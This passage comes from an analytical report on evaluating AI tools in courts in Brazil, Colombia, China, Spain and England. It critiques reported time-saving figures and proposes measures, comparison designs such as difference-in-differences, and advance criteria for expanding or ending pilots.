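The same entry reports that nobody could yet measure a relevant gain in productivity, because staff reviewed VICTOR's suggestions the same way they analysed appeals without it. If VICTOR takes 5 seconds and a clerk then still spends 44 minutes examining the appeal, the total is 44 minutes and 5 seconds. Staff may have changed their routine since 2023, but if so, the court should be able to show how long they take now.

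Salomão and colleagues also describe Athos, a tool that groups similar appeals at the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters. One of the court's units used to need 32 people to identify repetitive appeals and now needs six, who reportedly do it better. This figure is more useful than VICTOR's because it measures staff work. But the figure comes from the court itself, and the court's AI team said it could not properly measure the tool's effects without auditing other departments.

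### PretorIA: a figure from a different system

Colombia's Constitutional Court receives every ruling in the country on a *tutela*, a fast claim to protect a fundamental right. In 2019 it received 620,242 case files and issued 404 *tutela* judgments, so most of the work is choosing which cases to review. PretorIA labels the rulings by topic to help staff choose.

The two-minute figure seems to predate PretorIA. Derechos Digitales' *IA e inclusión*, a study written in December 2020, traces a similar claim to the laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires that developed the software. According to the laboratory, its system processed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and suggested the 32 most urgent. The dates suggest that this was a short trial of Prometea, a system from the Buenos Aires prosecution service, between November 2018 and January 2019. PretorIA was a new program with different functions,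 and the court did not expect to start using it until 2021. At the time of the study, PretorIA followed human-written rules and used no machine learning, so it was not yet an AI tool in the sense used here.

Other time savings attributed to PretorIA also come from Prometea, the Argentine system. *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), from Universidad del Rosario, which led the Colombian project, cites a development bank study of Prometea. In that study, the time for a procurement document fell from 90 minutes to one, and the time for requests to send a case to trial fell from 167 days to 38. The second figure at least covers a whole procedure, but it comes from prosecutors in another country.

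Derechos Digitales suggested that the court measure PretorIA by timing how long its legal interns take to summarise a case with and without the software, and by counting how many files each monthly selection panel gets through. As VICTOR shows, a label saves time only if staff stop looking for the same information themselves. Derechos Digitales was therefore too optimistic in expecting efficiency gains to come easily because a computer labels text faster than a person.

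### Shenzhen: 249 more cases per judge

The Shenzhen figure measures finished cases, which makes it the most relevant of the three. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) attributes it to a social media post by the city's Intermediate People's Court. The average judge closed 744 cases in 2025, which implies 495 the year before. A white paper published in September 2026 repeats the number. Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in the province, reports that the white paper also credits better case management, more specialised courts and efforts to motivate staff.

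The choice of years makes the comparison harder to interpret. The system went into use for civil and commercial cases across the city on 28 June 2024, so judges already had it for half of the "before" year. Its developers have also updated it more than 500 times, so the figure doesn't describe any single version.

A bigger problem is that the number of judges may have fallen. The courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025, an average of 744 per judge, which implies about 1,040 judges. An earlier article by Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, gave the number as 1,173, with an average of nearly 600 cases a year. With 1,173 judges, the average for 2025 would have been 660. The sources may count judges or cases differently, but if judges left and their colleagues took over their cases, the average would have risen without any software.

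The system's first three months show the same pattern. According to Newsgd, the courts closed 31 percent more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number closed per judge rose by 48.5 percent. Both figures can be correct only if about 12 percent fewer judges handled the cases, or if the courts changed how they counted judges.

Other Chinese courts also closed more cases in 2025. The Supreme People's Court's work report gives an increase of 8.9 percent for all courts, and GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2026) gives 18.9 percent for civil and commercial cases at first instance. If Shenzhen's average had grown at those rates, it would have risen by 44 or 94 cases, which leaves 155 to 205 of the actual 249-case rise unexplained. This calculation is rough, because the national figures are totals rather than averages and other courts were also introducing AI on the top court's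 orders. Shenzhen's judges probably became more productive, but we can't tell from these data how much of that was due to the tool.

### Figures from Spain and England

Spain's justice ministry has published results for software that automates part of the procedure for claiming debts. El Derecho's *Justicia incorpora soluciones de inteligencia artificial y robotización* (2026) reports 350,000 automated tasks and 41,000 hours saved, or about seven minutes per task. It doesn't explain whether anyone timed the tasks or the ministry multiplied the number of tasks by an assumed time saving.

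In Murcia, where courts use the software, payment-order cases now take 161 days less on average, which matters to people waiting for their money. But the article doesn't mention the number of cases or any comparison with courts that lacked the software. Some of the gain may come from ordinary automation, which carries out fixed steps without AI.

In June 2026, the UK Government estimated that Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes probation officers' meetings in England and Wales, "could free up" the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year. That is 450,000 hours if a day means 24 hours, but about 141,000 if it means a working day of seven and a half hours. The announcement gives no results for the similar tool on trial in the immigration and asylum tribunals, and the Crown Court assistants had not yet been built. The Law Society's request that the government publish its trial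 results therefore remains important.

None of these Spanish or English figures comes from an independent evaluation. Academic articles can make such claims look better supported than they are. Ferrari and colleagues, for example, write that some systems have cut case processing time by over 50 percent, but their source is a page by IBM, which sells AI.

The randomised trial in Pakistan has a much stronger design, but even it was not fully independent, because the researchers had built the chatbot. A court that wants an independent evaluation could let a university choose the comparison courts, hold the data and publish the result without the supplier's approval.

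### Why a faster step may not shorten a case

Suppose the builder's claim takes 310 days, of which 270 are spent waiting for a hearing. If software cuts a clerk's examination of the claim from 44 minutes to five seconds, the clerk saves time, but the case still takes 310 days because the next free hearing date is the same.

In another invented example, clerks can prepare 80 cases a month and judges can hear 50. A tool that lets the clerks prepare 120 doesn't increase the number of hearings, and the backlog of cases waiting for a judge grows by 70 a month instead of 30. The court would benefit only if it moved some clerks to tasks that let the judges hear more cases. With Athos, too, whether appeals now finish sooner depends partly on what the other 26 people are doing.

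Even when a tool helps a judge issue more rulings, some of the work may move to the appeal court. If a judge goes from 600 rulings a year to 696 and the losing side appeals in 10 percent of cases, appeals rise from 60 to about 70. If the rulings become less convincing and the appeal rate rises to 13 percent, there will be about 90 appeals, 50 percent more than before. Some litigants then wait longer for a final decision, even though the first court has become faster.

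Shenzhen reports the opposite. Its appeal rate fell by 48 percent, and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65 percent, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. With 50 percent more cases per judge, this would mean about a fifth fewer appeals per judge. The result is encouraging, but the national appeal rate in civil and commercial cases also fell, by 19.5 percent to 2.88 percent, according to *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* by the Xinhua reporter 冯 (2026).

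Reversal rates are also easy to misread. Suppose the parties appeal 100 of a court's 1,000 rulings and the higher court reverses 20. The next year, again out of 1,000 rulings, they appeal 50 and the higher court reverses 15. The share of all rulings reversed has fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent, but the share of appeals that succeed has risen from 20 to 30 percent. A court that publishes only one of these rates can make the second year look better or worse than the first, depending on which it chooses.

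### What to measure

A court should choose its measures before the pilot starts, or it will be tempted to report the ones that improved.

| Subject | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days from filing to the final result, including appeals, for all cases filed in the same month | The average for closed cases rises when a court clears its oldest files |
| Quality | Serious errors in a random sample of rulings, marked by outside judges who don't know which involved AI | Good writing can hide weak reasoning |
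| Appeals and reversals | Both as a share of all rulings, followed for at least a year | Parties may not appeal over errors they can't see |
| Fairness | Waiting times and results for people with and without lawyers, and by language, sex and ethnic group | A good average can hide a group that does worse |
| Workload | Judges' hours, including evenings and time spent checking, from diaries kept in random weeks | Rulings per judge also rise when judges work longer |
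| Public trust | A survey of winners and losers in courts with and without the tool | People who win tend to be happier with the court |

Courts need separate figures for each group of litigants to measure fairness, because a tool can help most people and still harm a minority. If three-quarters of litigants have lawyers and their cases end 30 days sooner, while everyone else's end ten days later, the average still improves by 20 days. This could happen if the tool handles lawyers' typed pleadings well but leaves handwritten letters from people without lawyers to an overworked clerk.

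Trust can also differ between groups. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Black participants rated judges' decisions involving AI as fairer and more legitimate than White and Hispanic participants did. Courts should therefore not assume that the groups with the most reason to distrust judges will also be the most opposed to AI.

### Comparing pilot courts with similar courts

Suppose each judge in the pilot courts decides 50 cases a month before getting the tool and 58 a year later. Over the same year, judges in similar courts without the tool go from 50 to 54, perhaps because a new law simplified some claims. If the court administration announces a gain of eight cases per judge, it is probably overstating the tool's effect.

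effect of the tool = (58 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 4 cases a month

The tool therefore accounts for four of the additional cases, not eight. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool the pilot courts would have changed as much as the others did. The administration can check whether that is plausible by comparing how the two groups changed over the two or three years before the pilot.

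The assumption often fails because of how the pilot courts were chosen. Courts that volunteer may have more energetic managers. Courts picked because they had an unusually bad year will probably improve somewhat without the tool. It is better to invite applications, draw the first courts by lot and give the tool to the rest a year later. China may be able to do this. 23 courts in 11 provinces are testing Shenzhen's system, Sina News reported in September 2026, and dozens more cities are due to get it. If the top court drew lots to decide which of those cities get it first, the cities still waiting would provide the comparison that Shenzhen's own figures lack.

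The two groups should also be treated alike in other respects. If the pilot courts get extra clerks along with the tool, nobody can tell which of them helped. Judges in the comparison courts may use public chatbots, as many did in Pakistan, and then the pilot measures only what the official tool adds beyond those chatbots. A judge can also decide 58 cases instead of 50 just by taking more undefended claims, so the administration should compare cases of the same type or give each type a fixed weight.

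A difference of four cases can also arise by chance. Suppose a court's change from one year to the next typically differs from the average change by five cases (the standard deviation). With ten courts in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about one case to a gain of nearly nine. With 20 in each group, the range narrows to a gain of roughly one to seven. Adding more judges from the same few courts helps much less, because a new manager or a broken computer system affects every judge in the court.

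### Deciding in advance when to expand, change or end a pilot

The court should publish its criteria before it sees any data, just as it sets in advance the limits for suspending a faulty tool. The thresholds below are examples for a pilot with 20 courts in each group.

The court expands use of the tool if judges decide at least three more cases a month than they would have without it, as estimated from the comparison, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain of four cases in the illustration would pass this test. Judges' working hours must also not have risen, no group of litigants may be clearly worse off, and the outside judges should find no meaningful increase in serious errors. If they review 500 rulings from each group and find serious errors in 2 percent of both, the true rates could still differ by nearly two percentage points, so greater certainty requires a larger sample.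 The court should still ask whether spending the same money on clerks would have produced more rulings.

If the tool saves time but causes a fixable problem, the court fixes the problem and runs the pilot for another six months. For example, it might restrict a drafting tool to payment orders if all the gains came from those, or have a clerk help people without lawyers if their cases had become slower. It should allow only one extension, because otherwise a weak tool can stay in "pilot" for years.

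The pilot ends if serious errors clearly increase, if the plausible range lies entirely below three additional cases a month, or if the changed version still doesn't meet the criteria. If the range is wide enough to include both zero and a large gain, the pilot was too small to show whether the tool helps. The court can then extend the pilot to more courts, or admit that it doesn't know and stop paying for the tool.

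Most reversals on appeal will come only after the court has decided whether to expand the pilot. Any expansion should therefore begin with a limited number of courts and a contract that the judiciary can end. Someone should keep tracking the pilot's rulings on appeal for another year, and the court should undo the expansion if they are overturned more often than rulings from the comparison courts.
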